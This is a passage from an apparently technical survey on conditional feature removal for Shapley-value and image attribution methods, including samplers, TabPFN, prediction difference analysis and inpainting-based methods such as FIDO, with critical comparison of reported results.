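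Frye and colleagues built a closely related version with three networks. Besides the encoder $q(z \mid x)$ and the decoder $p(x \mid z)$, it has a masked encoder $r(z \mid x_S)$, which must infer the hidden numbers from the kept features alone. The distribution of completed rows is then

$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz.$$

To sample from it, one draws $z$ from the masked encoder and a row from the decoder. Training maximizes

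$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid x_S)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the row. The second penalizes the masked encoder for disagreeing with the encoder that has the complete row. The third, with strength $\beta$, keeps the hidden numbers close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, so that nearby values of $z$ decode to similar rows.

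The decoder draws each feature separately once $z$ is fixed, so the completed rows lose any relationship between removed features that $z$ fails to capture. The number of latent dimensions in $z$ therefore matters. Frye and colleagues tried two, four, eight and sixteen. Two worked best for a table of eight abalone measurements, where weights and lengths are tightly correlated, while a census table with thirteen features needed eight.

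Autoencoders also take much more work to train than the other samplers. Olsen and colleagues trained VAEAC for 200 passes through simulated data, but for 40,000 passes through the abalone table.

### Scoring a sampler without the true distribution

Tuning a sampler or comparing it with another requires a measure of its error, but nobody knows the true $v(S)$ for a real table. Frye and colleagues proposed a score that does not require the true value. They hide some features of a row that the sampler has not seen and compare the estimate $\hat v(S)$ with the model's output on the complete row. The score is the average squared difference over many rows and coalitions.

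The output on the complete row is not the quantity that $\hat v(S)$ is supposed to estimate. To see why the comparison still works, write the difference as

$$f(X) - \hat v(S) = \big(f(X) - v(S)\big) + \big(v(S) - \hat v(S)\big).$$

Now square both sides and average over all rows with the same kept values $x_S$. The second bracket is constant over these rows, and the first averages to zero because $v(S)$ is by definition their mean output. The cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves

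$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - \hat v(S))^2 \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \operatorname{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big) + \big(v(S) - \hat v(S)\big)^2.$$

The variance is unavoidable because the kept features do not fully determine the output. It is the same for every sampler, so the difference between two samplers' scores equals the difference between their squared estimation errors.

The earlier example of a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which agrees with $x_1$ 90 percent of the time, shows the size of the two parts. Given $x_1$, the output is certain, so the error is zero. Given $x_2$, the output still has a variance of 0.09, so the true conditional values have an average error of 0.045 over the two coalitions. Given $x_2$, marginal removal estimates 0.5 where the true conditional value is 0.9 or 0.1. This adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the error for that coalition and raises the average to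 0.125.

Even a perfect sampler cannot score zero. For the drug survey, where Frye and colleagues could match rows exactly, the best possible score was 0.0436. Averaging $M$ draws from the true conditional distribution adds an error whose variance is the unavoidable variance divided by $M$, so using 250 draws raises the score by 0.4 percent.

The table the sampler uses must also exclude the rows used for scoring. Otherwise, exact matching could match a unique row to itself and return $f(x)$ for every coalition. It would then get a perfect score of zero, even though its attributions would be worthless.

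Olsen and colleagues note two limits of the score. It ranks samplers but does not show how close any of them is to the truth, because the unavoidable part of the score is unknown for most tables. It also measures errors in $v(S)$ rather than in the Shapley values, where errors from different coalitions may cancel. In their simulations, where the true Shapley values were known, the two kinds of error gave very similar rankings, so the score is a reasonable substitute for Shapley value error on the tables they tested.

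### How the samplers compare

By 2022 there were many ways to estimate conditional Shapley values but little evidence about which to use, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* called for systematic evaluations. The study by Olsen and colleagues is the most thorough evaluation among the works discussed here. It covers the samplers above as well as regression models that predict the output directly from the kept features, using either a separate model for each coalition or one model for all of them.

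Olsen and colleagues' main simulations used eight normally distributed features, with a correlation of $\rho^{|i-j|}$ between features $i$ and $j$ and $\rho$ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. Across simulations, the outcome ranged from a weighted sum of the features to a mixture of nonlinear terms and interactions. They gave each method 1,000 training rows and used it to explain the predictions for 250 others. Because they knew the features' distribution, they could draw as many samples as they liked from the true conditional distributions and compute nearly exact Shapley values.

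When the features were independent, marginal removal and conditional inference trees did well. With correlated features, the Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate in most settings. Trees and VAEAC usually came next at low and moderate correlations. Separate regressions improved as the correlation rose and overtook them at 0.9, where marginal removal was often the worst method. These rankings changed little with 100 or 5,000 training rows, although marginal removal did relatively better with only 100, too few to learn the dependence well.

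The Gaussian method's success on normally distributed data is unsurprising. When Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Burr-distributed features, the Burr method was the most accurate, VAEAC was generally second and the Gaussian method did worse. A sampler that assumes the right distribution has a large advantage, but analysts seldom know the distribution of real data.

They therefore also tested the methods on four public datasets. The abalone data have seven continuous features with an average correlation of 0.89, and the model predicts the animal's age. The diabetes data have ten features and only 332 training rows. The wine data have eleven features, mostly skewed and weakly correlated, and a random forest predicts quality. The Adult census data have fourteen features, many of them categorical, and 30,000 training rows. The table gives the mean squared error described above.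 Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel-weighted rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
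| Best separate regression | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |

On the abalone data, the choice between marginal and conditional removal matters far more than the choice among the conditional methods in the table, except for the Burr distribution, which scored 5.640. On the wine data, the Burr distribution scored 0.202, which was worse than marginal removal. The Gaussian method was competitive only on the diabetes data, where most columns look roughly normal. On the skewed wine data, it did worse than weighting similar rows.

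VAEAC was the most consistent sampler, although weighted rows beat it on the wine data. The best regressions did slightly better than the samplers, usually when they had the same form as the model being explained. For example, a random forest was the best method for explaining the random forest on that data. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, since Olsen and colleagues tuned many of the regressions but used default settings for most samplers.

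### Running times and larger tables

With most samplers, running the model on the completed rows takes most of the time. In one simulation with eight features, explaining 250 predictions with 250 draws for each of 254 coalitions required 15,875,000 model calls. The Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time, of which only about 80 seconds went into drawing values. A linear model would have taken about three seconds for the same number of calls. Weighted rows took nine minutes and conditional inference trees took fourteen, because both methods use fewer distinct replacements and weight them.

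A regression avoids these calls once it has been trained. The most accurate one in that simulation took about 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 predictions in about half a second. But training can be the bottleneck on larger tables. On the Adult data, VAEAC took five and a half days of processor time to explain 162 predictions, while the best separate regression took 35 days. Olsen and colleagues left conditional inference trees out of that comparison because the trees would have taken too long.

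Given these trade-offs, they advise that marginal removal is enough when the features are nearly independent, and that a parametric method is best when its distribution is roughly right. Otherwise, they suggest a sampler such as VAEAC or a separate regression similar to the model being explained. A sampler is convenient for explaining several models trained on the same table, because its replacement values depend only on the data and can be reused. A regression is better for producing many explanations quickly, but a new one must be trained for each model.

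Aas and colleagues released their methods in shapr, a package for the programming language R, and Olsen and colleagues used it to compute their Shapley values. It does not need to go through all $n!$ orders. Once it has the estimates $\hat v(S)$, it finds the attributions that minimize

$$\sum_{S} k(S)\Big(\hat v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Big)^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

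The weight $k(S)$ is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the software uses a very large number instead. With eight features, a coalition of one or seven features has 20 times the weight of a coalition of four. For tables with more features, Kernel SHAP samples coalitions according to these weights and solves the same problem using only the sampled coalitions.

Sampling coalitions reduces the number of conditional distributions to estimate, but does not make each one easier. Olsen and colleagues expect accuracy to fall in higher dimensions, and suggest grouping related columns to keep the problem small. Since none of their real tables had more than fourteen features, the rankings above may not carry over to tables with hundreds of features.

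### Foundation models for tables

Fitting a separate regression for each coalition is accurate but slow, because it means training thousands of models. Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this training in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes labelled and unlabelled rows as a single input and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without updating its parameters.

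To estimate $v(S)$, Olsen and Christensen give TabPFN only the kept columns of the training rows, with the explained model's outputs as labels, and have it predict the label of $x_S$. This works because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, as derived above. The method is an alternative to sampling, since TabPFN never fills in the removed values.

They repeated the hardest type of simulation from the earlier study and used the same real tables, models and splits. In the simulation, TabPFN was more accurate than the trees and VAEAC at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, but the Gaussian and copula methods remained more accurate on normally distributed data. On the abalone and diabetes data, TabPFN had the lowest scores of any method, 1.135 and 0.125, though the best earlier score on diabetes was 0.126.

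On a second version of the abalone table, which includes the animal's sex, TabPFN lowered the best score from 1.180 to 1.142. Olsen and Christensen report this as a gain of 3.3 percent. The percentage is a poor measure of how much the estimates improved, because both scores include the same unavoidable variance. If that variance were 1.10, for example, the estimation error would have fallen by almost half.

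Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method where it does not win. That is fair for the Adult data, where it scored 0.029 against 0.026, but not for the wine data. Its best score there was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for the random forest and 0.088 for weighted rows. Marginal removal scored 0.145, so TabPFN improved on it by only about a fifth as much as the random forest did. They note that a random forest's output changes in jumps, which a smooth regression has trouble imitating, and TabPFN also did worse in simulations when the model was a random forest.

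The time savings are large but hard to measure exactly. On the Adult data, the most accurate TabPFN runs took about three days on a GPU, while the best earlier regression took 35 days of CPU time. TabPFN normally averages eight passes over slightly altered inputs, but a single pass took about eleven hours and scored almost the same.

TabPFN also accepts missing values, but it performed badly when given the complete training table with the removed features of $x$ marked as missing. On the abalone data, one version scored 5.074 this way, against 1.136 when given only the kept columns. Olsen and Christensen suspect that the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN contained few examples with entire columns missing. Adding training rows with the same gaps brought the scores much closer to those of the separate regressions but increased running times. Olsen and Christensen suggest training such a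 model on tables with whole columns missing, which would let one network handle every coalition.

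## Patch sampling in images: prediction difference analysis

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which is too many to estimate a separate conditional distribution for every coalition, as the studies of small tables did. Leave-one-out scores require less computation. *Explaining classifications for individual instances* (Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, 2008) proposed them for classifiers in general, under the name prediction difference analysis. A feature's score is the change in the predicted probability of a class when the feature's value is unknown.

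For most classifiers, the prediction without the feature, $p(c \mid x_{-i})$, has to be an average of the predictions over the values the feature could take. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko treated the feature as independent of the others and weighted each value by its overall frequency, which makes their method a form of marginal removal.

### Weight of evidence

One of their measures of the change is the weight of evidence, the difference in log odds with and without the feature:

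$$\mathrm{WE}_i = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{-i})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{-i})}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives a fruit a probability of 0.8 of being an apple if it is red and 0.2 if it is green, and half of all fruit in the data are red. Removing the colour gives the average probability, 0.5. For a red fruit, this lowers the odds of "apple" from 4:1 to 1:1, so the colour contributes 2 bits of evidence for "apple". For a green fruit it contributes −2 bits, because removing the colour raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5. If the other features already made red 90 percent likely, conditional removal would give an average of 0.74, and the red colour would contribute only about 0.5 bits.

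Log odds magnify changes in probability near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.961 also scores 2 bits, and a probability of exactly 1 has infinite odds. To avoid infinite scores, the method first replaces each probability $p$ with $(pN + 1)/(N + K)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes.

### Sliding a patch over the image

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted the method to images with two changes. They removed small squares instead of single pixels, because they expected a network to be fairly robust to the loss of one pixel. They also replaced the independence assumption, since a pixel's value depends heavily on the pixels around it. The algorithm works as follows:

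1. Place a window of $k \times k$ pixels on the image, inside a larger patch of $l \times l$ pixels.
2. Draw new values for the window from a multivariate normal distribution, conditioned on the pixels of the larger patch that lie outside the window.
3. Run the classifier on the completed image. Repeat the draw $S$ times and average the predicted probabilities.
4. Compute the weight of evidence and add it to the total of every pixel in the window.
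5. Move the window by one pixel and start again. When the window has covered the whole image, divide each pixel's total by the number of windows that contained it.

Step 2 relies on the assumptions that distant pixels add little information once the nearby ones are known, and that neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere in the image. The same normal distribution can then be used at every position. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the work, estimated the distribution's mean and covariance from about 25,000 patches of ImageNet photographs. The conditional mean and covariance follow from the same two formulas as for tables.

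The standard settings were $k = 10$, $l = 14$ and 10 samples. The window then holds 300 colour values, which the sampler predicts from a border two pixels wide. A 224-by-224 image has 46,225 window positions, so one explanation takes 462,250 runs of the classifier. On the hardware of the time, this took 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, three convolutional networks from 2012 to 2014.

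The method produces maps in which red pixels mark evidence for a class and blue pixels mark evidence against it. In a picture that GoogLeNet correctly classified as a cockatoo, the bird's face was red and parts of its body were blue. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the white body also suggested a white wolf, the network's second choice. In a picture of a hot-air balloon, VGG relied strongly on the basket, perhaps because the basket distinguishes a balloon from a parachute.

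### Conditional against marginal sampling

For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues filled the window with patches from the same location in other photographs, which is marginal sampling. They report that conditional sampling gave more specific maps, concentrated around the object. In a picture of a saxophone, only marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

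The evidence for this is almost entirely visual. The two printed comparisons, an ostrich and a saxophone, come from a small set of images that the paper calls representative. The paper also shows 34 randomly chosen images, but these compare its method with gradient maps, not with marginal sampling. No test measured which kind of map better matched what the network used.

Zintgraf and colleagues consider the lower scores of predictable pixels a merit, because such pixels are redundant, and they expect better generative models to lower these scores further. This follows from the limit on conditional leave-one-out scores derived earlier, but it makes the sharper maps harder to interpret. Objects have edges and markings, which are harder to predict than sky or a plain wall, so a map can concentrate on an object partly because the object's pixels are hard to predict. A result from the earlier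 version hints at this effect: with a single-pixel window, the highest scores for AlexNet lay along the outlines of objects.

### Hidden units and brain scans

The same calculation works inside a network. Let $h$ be the values in one layer and $z(h)$ the value of a unit in a later layer. The effect of unit $i$ is the activation difference

$$\mathrm{AD}_i = z(h) - \mathbb{E}\left[z(h_{-i}, H_i) \mid h_{-i}\right],$$

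a plain difference, since these values are not probabilities and have no odds. If $h$ is the input image, the score shows which pixels activate a hidden unit. Zintgraf and colleagues averaged such maps over all units of a feature map, a group of units that apply the same filter at different positions. In the middle of GoogLeNet, one feature map responded mostly to the eyes of animals and another mostly to the background.

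They also compared the output probabilities with the scores that the network computes just before converting them into probabilities. For a picture of an elephant, the score maps for three elephant species looked alike, because the same characteristics support all three. The probability maps differed, and the network distinguished the species by their ears. A pixel can therefore lower a class's probability merely because it supports a competing class more.

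Their medical example used brain scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on twelve slices of each scan. It reached 69.3 percent accuracy on equal numbers of patients and healthy people, where guessing would give 50 percent. Each window was a cube three voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide. Since the scans were aligned, a voxel's position helped predict its value, and conditioning on position as well made the maps slightly easier to interpret. Zintgraf and colleagues claim no medical validity for the result.

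They found their maps less scattered and more specific to each patient than the regression weights, which neuroscientists often plot instead. But the weights fully describe how a logistic regression uses the voxels, because the log odds are a weighted sum of the voxels. As in the linear models discussed earlier, the score multiplies each weight by how much the voxel's value differs from its expected value, which makes the map specific to the patient. Some of the map's smoothness probably comes from averaging each voxel's score over as many as 27 overlapping cubes.

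### What a normal distribution can draw

Zhou and Kainz (2018) object in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* that the normal distribution models natural images poorly, and that a local patch can mean different things in different surroundings. For example, a border two pixels wide does not show whether the missing square belongs to a dog's face or a rug. The limits of the normal distribution described for tables also apply here. The average of the draws can continue a colour gradient but cannot produce an eye, and the sampler adds as much random texture to a clear sky as to gravel. The completed image therefore still differs from a real photograph, though less obviously than an image with a grey square does.

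Their other objection is that ten samples are too few. Zintgraf and colleagues had seen no significant difference with more samples, but when Zhou and Kainz varied the number at one window of one image, the estimate fluctuated strongly when there were few samples. The log odds amplify such errors when the classifier is confident. If the true average is 0.999 and the samples give 0.998, the score changes by about one bit.

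They replaced the ten draws with the conditional mean, so that each window needs only one run:

$$p(c \mid x_{-w}) \approx p\big(c \mid x_{-w},\; \mathbb{E}[X_w \mid \text{border}]\big).$$

Averaging the inputs gives the same result as averaging the outputs if the network is linear. For the usual nonlinear layers it is a good approximation when the draws vary little. On 200 images, the error for AlexNet, measured against a reference of 500 draws at a fixed window, was close to zero in more than half of the cases. Averaging the inputs made the method about ten times faster and the maps cleaner.

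In a picture of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave the highest scores to a large area of wall beside her, but the faster version did not. When Zhou and Kainz went back to averages of ten draws, the wall received high scores again, which suggests that sampling noise had produced that part of the map. However, the mean of many plausible patches is smoother than any of them, so the faster version in effect measures the response to a blurred square.

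### Evidence outside the patch

Even with a better sampler, the classifier often does not need the pixels in a single window. A 10-by-10-pixel window covers only 0.2 percent of a 224-by-224 image. *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, the description of an R package that includes the 2008 method, already notes that the method may miss explanations that a model expresses redundantly.

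Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, show how large the effect can be. They removed one zebra's head from a photograph of two zebras and ran five networks on the result. The probability of "zebra" barely changed, so by this measure the head has almost no relevance to the classification. The probability stayed at 0.9999 in AlexNet, rose from 0.9985 to 0.9987 in ResNet and fell from 0.9805 to 0.9711 in DenseNet, the largest change of the five.

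Part of this comes from using differences in probability. In VGG, the fall from 0.9999 to 0.9995 is a difference of only 0.0004, but it is a loss of roughly 2 bits of evidence. Gu and Tresp also tried using the network's scores before they are converted into probabilities, and report that this did not always help, for example with ResNet.

Their remedy reverses the procedure by removing everything except one patch, which they enlarge to the full input size and classify. If a model outputs the maximum of three binary features and the input is $(1,1,0)$, removing any single feature doesn't change the output, so all three score zero. The reversed method gives them scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. On VGG it took 43 seconds per image instead of 87 minutes, because it needs no sampler and moves the patch in steps of five pixels.

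It also did better in a test on 1,000 images. The test placed a 9-by-9 square of constant colour over the image at each map's highest-scoring spot and measured the fall in log odds, so it has the weaknesses of baseline replacement. An enlarged scrap of fur is itself an unusual input, and Gu and Tresp acknowledge that the method suits only classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and position. Another response is to vary the size of the removed region, as in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which also uses prediction differences.

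### PredDiff: interactions and Shapley values

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, address redundancy by measuring interactions between removed regions. Let $m_Y$ be the average output when region $Y$ is removed, $m_Z$ the average without $Z$, and $m_{YZ}$ the average without both. Their joint effect is

$$J_{YZ} = m_Y + m_Z - m_{YZ} - f(x).$$

Adding $J_{YZ}$ to the separate scores $f(x) - m_Y$ and $f(x) - m_Z$ gives $f(x) - m_{YZ}$, the score for removing both regions together.

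Their example is a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two independent binary features is 1. Critics had used this model to argue against the 2008 method, which gives both features a score of zero for the input $(1,1)$. The redundant evidence now produces a positive joint effect. The average output is 0.75, so the joint effect is $1 + 1 - 0.75 - 1 = 0.25$, which is the entire difference between the output and its average.

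Testing features in pairs does not always reveal redundancy. If the model has three such features and all of them are 1, removing any two still leaves the output at 1, so every single-feature score and every pairwise joint effect is zero. Only the three-way interaction is positive. In a photograph with zebra stripes in hundreds of patches, the redundancy may involve too many regions to test in combination.

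A feature's Shapley value averages its contribution over all orders in which the $n$ features can be added. With conditional removal, its PredDiff score is its contribution in the orders where it comes last, which make up $1/n$ of the total. In the terms of *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), PredDiff measures the full effect of a feature or patch, including all its interactions, while conditional Shapley values measure a partial effect.

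Blücher and colleagues argue that PredDiff benefits from considering each region last, with the rest of the image already present. Most Shapley coalitions require an infiller to fill in a large part of the image, which current infillers do badly, whereas PredDiff requires it to fill in only the region under study. PredDiff also needs fewer model calls. On handwritten digits divided into about 50 regions, its maps settled within 50 calls per score, while sampled Shapley values were still noisy after several hundred. The two kinds of map looked broadly similar. The drawback of removing only a small region is that the rest of the evidence stays in the image.

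For classifiers, they also recommend using the logarithm of the probability instead of the log odds. If two regions provide independent evidence about the class, their joint effect should be zero, and they show that log odds and plain probabilities both violate this. On their scale, the red colour of the fruit contributes 0.68 bits instead of 2. The result requires drawing the two regions independently, so some completed images contain pairs of patches that do not belong together. Blücher and colleagues consider this a smaller error than the infiller's own errors.

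Their experiments provide little evidence about how good the infiller needs to be. For the digits, they used an autoencoder, and the joint effects were plausible. In a 5, the characteristic gap interacted most strongly with the corner that encloses it. For photographs of birds, they filled each region with a single colour drawn at random from the picture, and the result resembles a blank patch more than plausible content. They left a systematic comparison of infillers on large image datasets to future work.

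## Filling masked image regions with generative inpainting

Prediction difference analysis removes one small window at a time, so most of the evidence for a class stays in the picture. A search over masks can remove evidence from several places at once, but it leaves large, irregular holes that a normal distribution fitted to small patches cannot fill convincingly. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) fills these holes with an inpainter, a neural network that completes pictures with missing regions. The method is called FIDO because it fills in the regions that a random mask has dropped out.

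### How FIDO searches for a mask

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks. FIDO searches over probabilities instead. Each pixel $u$ has a probability $\theta_u$ of staying in the picture, and a mask $z$ comes from independent draws, with $z_u = 1$ for a kept pixel and $z_u = 0$ for a dropped one. The inpainter supplies a completion $\hat x$ given the kept pixels, and the classifier runs on the mixture

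$$x(z) = z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search works as follows:

1. Set every $\theta_u$ to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks and fill the gaps in each masked image.
3. Run the classifier on the filled images and compute a loss.
4. Change the probabilities in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 2 until 300 batches are done.

The final probabilities are the attribution map. One image took about a minute on a single GPU. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps, probably because the estimated gradients were too noisy.

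Step 4 needs the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta_u$, but a draw that can only be 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. FIDO therefore uses a relaxed mask, whose values can lie between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z_u = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u} + \log\frac{\epsilon_u}{1-\epsilon_u}\right]\right), \qquad \epsilon_u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

Here $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. All the randomness is in $\epsilon_u$, so $\tilde z_u$ changes smoothly with $\theta_u$ and gradients can pass through it. The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the values come to 0 or 1. Chang and colleagues used $\tau = 0.1$. With that temperature and $\theta_u = 0.5$, about 89 percent of draws lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The remaining draws blend the original pixel with its replacement, which makes the gradient slightly biased.

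FIDO also smooths the map by learning probabilities on a 56 by 56 grid, enlarging the grid to the size of the image, and penalizing differences between neighbouring cells. Without the coarse grid, some small artifacts appeared outside the objects even when an inpainter filled the masked regions.

### Two objectives

Let $s$ be the log odds that the classifier gives to the class. The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, and minimizes

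$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[s\big(x(z)\big) + \lambda \sum_u (1 - z_u)\Big].$$

The preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps the prediction alive when the inpainter replaces everything else, and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[-s\big(x(z)\big) + \lambda \sum_u z_u\Big].$$

In each case, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a larger region. The objectives can select different regions of the same image. If a photograph shows two zebras and either is enough for the classifier, the deletion region must include parts of both, while the preservation region needs only one.

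Chang and colleagues preferred preservation to deletion and used it for the rest of their experiments. Their classifiers distinguish 1,000 classes, so the deletion loss falls whenever probability moves to any of the other 999. The optimizer can lower it by selecting scattered pixels that merely confuse the network, as in adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Raising the probability of one particular class is harder, so preservation leaves fewer such shortcuts. In their example maps, deletion produced more stray marks, especially when the fill was a plain mean colour. They also suspected that an inpainter can fit background texture more easily.

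### Six ways to fill the gap

They compared six infillers. Three ignore the mask: the mean colour of the training images, a blurred copy of the photograph, and random colours. The other three use the kept pixels. One averages the kept pixels in a surrounding 15-by-15 window, one is a variational autoencoder, and one is DeepFill, an inpainting network trained together with a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real photographs.

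On 1,971 images, the share of each map's important pixels that lay outside the box people had drawn around the object was smallest with DeepFill. A second test, on 1,533 other images, removed pixels in order of attribution and counted how many it took to lower the log odds by a given fraction. FIDO with DeepFill needed the fewest. This test also used DeepFill to fill the gaps, which may favour the maps made with DeepFill, but the maps made with the autoencoder and the local average also did better than those made with the three simpler fills.

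Two further measures, on all 50,000 validation images of the ImageNet collection, gave conflicting results. Both draw the smallest box around the important pixels. Localization counts the box as wrong unless its overlap with a human-drawn box is more than half of their combined area. The saliency metric crops the picture to the box, enlarges the crop, runs the classifier on it and computes

$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p,$$

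where $a$ is the box's share of the image and $p$ the probability of the class. A small box that the classifier still recognizes gets a low score. Lower is better on both measures.

| Fill used by FIDO | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
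| DeepFill | 57.0% | −0.021 |

DeepFill gave the best saliency score and the worst localization. Chang and colleagues argue that localization is a poor test of their maps, since a classifier may need only a small part of an object. A box around a bird's head, for example, covers too little of the bird to count as correct. The maps can also include useful context, such as the net around a fish. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the saliency metric as the main evidence for the inpainter. A fixed box in the centre of every picture scored 0.414 on that metric, better than FIDO with any fill except DeepFill.

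The gain seems to depend on both the random masks and the inpainter. Chang and colleagues also added DeepFill to Meaningful Perturbation, a 2017 method by Fong and Vedaldi that adjusts a single continuous mask over a blurred image. DeepFill requires a mask that marks each pixel as either missing or present, so they had to choose a cut-off for the continuous mask. On 1,000 images, this combination scored 0.535 on the saliency metric with the best of eight cut-offs. FIDO scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with DeepFill.

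### Removing a bird

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, asked whether the same inpainter would improve existing methods. They first tested how well it removes an object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs with a segmentation network, filled each hole in four ways and ran a classifier on the results. The classifier recognized 92.3 percent of the original photographs.

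| Fill in place of the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| DeepFill | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurred or grey birds keep their outlines, which helps explain why the classifier could still name so many of them. Blurred objects remain three times as recognizable as inpainted ones, and grey objects 1.5 times, although Agarwal and Nguyen state that the ratio is three for both.

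Noise removed more evidence than inpainting did, but the noise-filled pictures were also the least similar to the originals on both image-similarity measures. A low recognition rate does not show that a fill is good, because strange pixels can lower the rate by disrupting the classifier. The inpainted pictures also keep a natural background, which may sometimes be enough to suggest the right species. Inpainting's advantage over noise is that the result looks like a photograph.

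In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a freight car correctly with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the probability to 0.391, but greying out pieces of the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The probability fell much less when the background was inpainted instead.

### One inpainter in three methods

Agarwal and Nguyen added DeepFill to three attribution methods and otherwise left each method unchanged. The first slides a 29-by-29-pixel grey patch across the image and records how much the class probability falls at each position. The second is LIME, which greys out random sets of superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). The third is a simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation, which they developed because adding the inpainter to the original did not help. It starts with nothing removed, adds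 the two mask cells with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability reaches chance level.

The methods were tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion score is the area under the deletion-test curve. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Localization error, usual fill | Localization error, DeepFill | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, DeepFill |
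|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Mask optimization | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The inpainter improved every score, but some of the gains were tiny. For mask optimization, the localization gain was about seven images out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. The original Meaningful Perturbation had an error of 29.35 percent, so about 93 percent of the total improvement came from simplifying the optimizer before the inpainter was added. For LIME, the gain was about 30 images. The sliding patch gained more, but a box around the entire picture already has an error of 39.7 percent, so the patch's map was hardly better than that box.

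The deletion scores fell by 11 to 14 percent. On Places365, a collection of scenes, they fell by between 6 percent for mask optimization and 24 percent for the sliding patch. Agarwal and Nguyen write that mask optimization with DeepFill beat all other methods on this test, but in their results LIME with DeepFill had the lowest score on both collections. On the saliency metric, the inpainter improved the scores of the sliding patch and mask optimization but made little difference to LIME.

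### Stability across settings

An explanation is less useful if it depends on settings the user picks arbitrarily. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times per image with different random samples and compared the maps by rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering of pixels. With 50 superpixels, the inpainter raised the average correlation from 0.57 to 0.67. With 150 superpixels, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.38, but the maps were still unstable.

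The other two methods gave mixed results. Across different sizes of the sliding patch, the inpainter raised the structural similarity of the maps from 0.70 to 0.78 but lowered their rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.32. For mask optimization across different mask sizes, it left the structural similarity at 0.48 and raised the rank correlation from 0.52 to 0.70.

The inpainter probably made LIME more stable because the classifier no longer misclassified the altered images in the same few ways. The classifier labelled 20.5 percent of the grey samples as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a hen-of-the-woods mushroom, whatever the photograph showed. With inpainted samples, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. If the probability of the class being explained is near zero for most samples, regardless of which superpixels are missing, there is little variation for LIME's linear model to fit.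 Plain LIME was still more stable on many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

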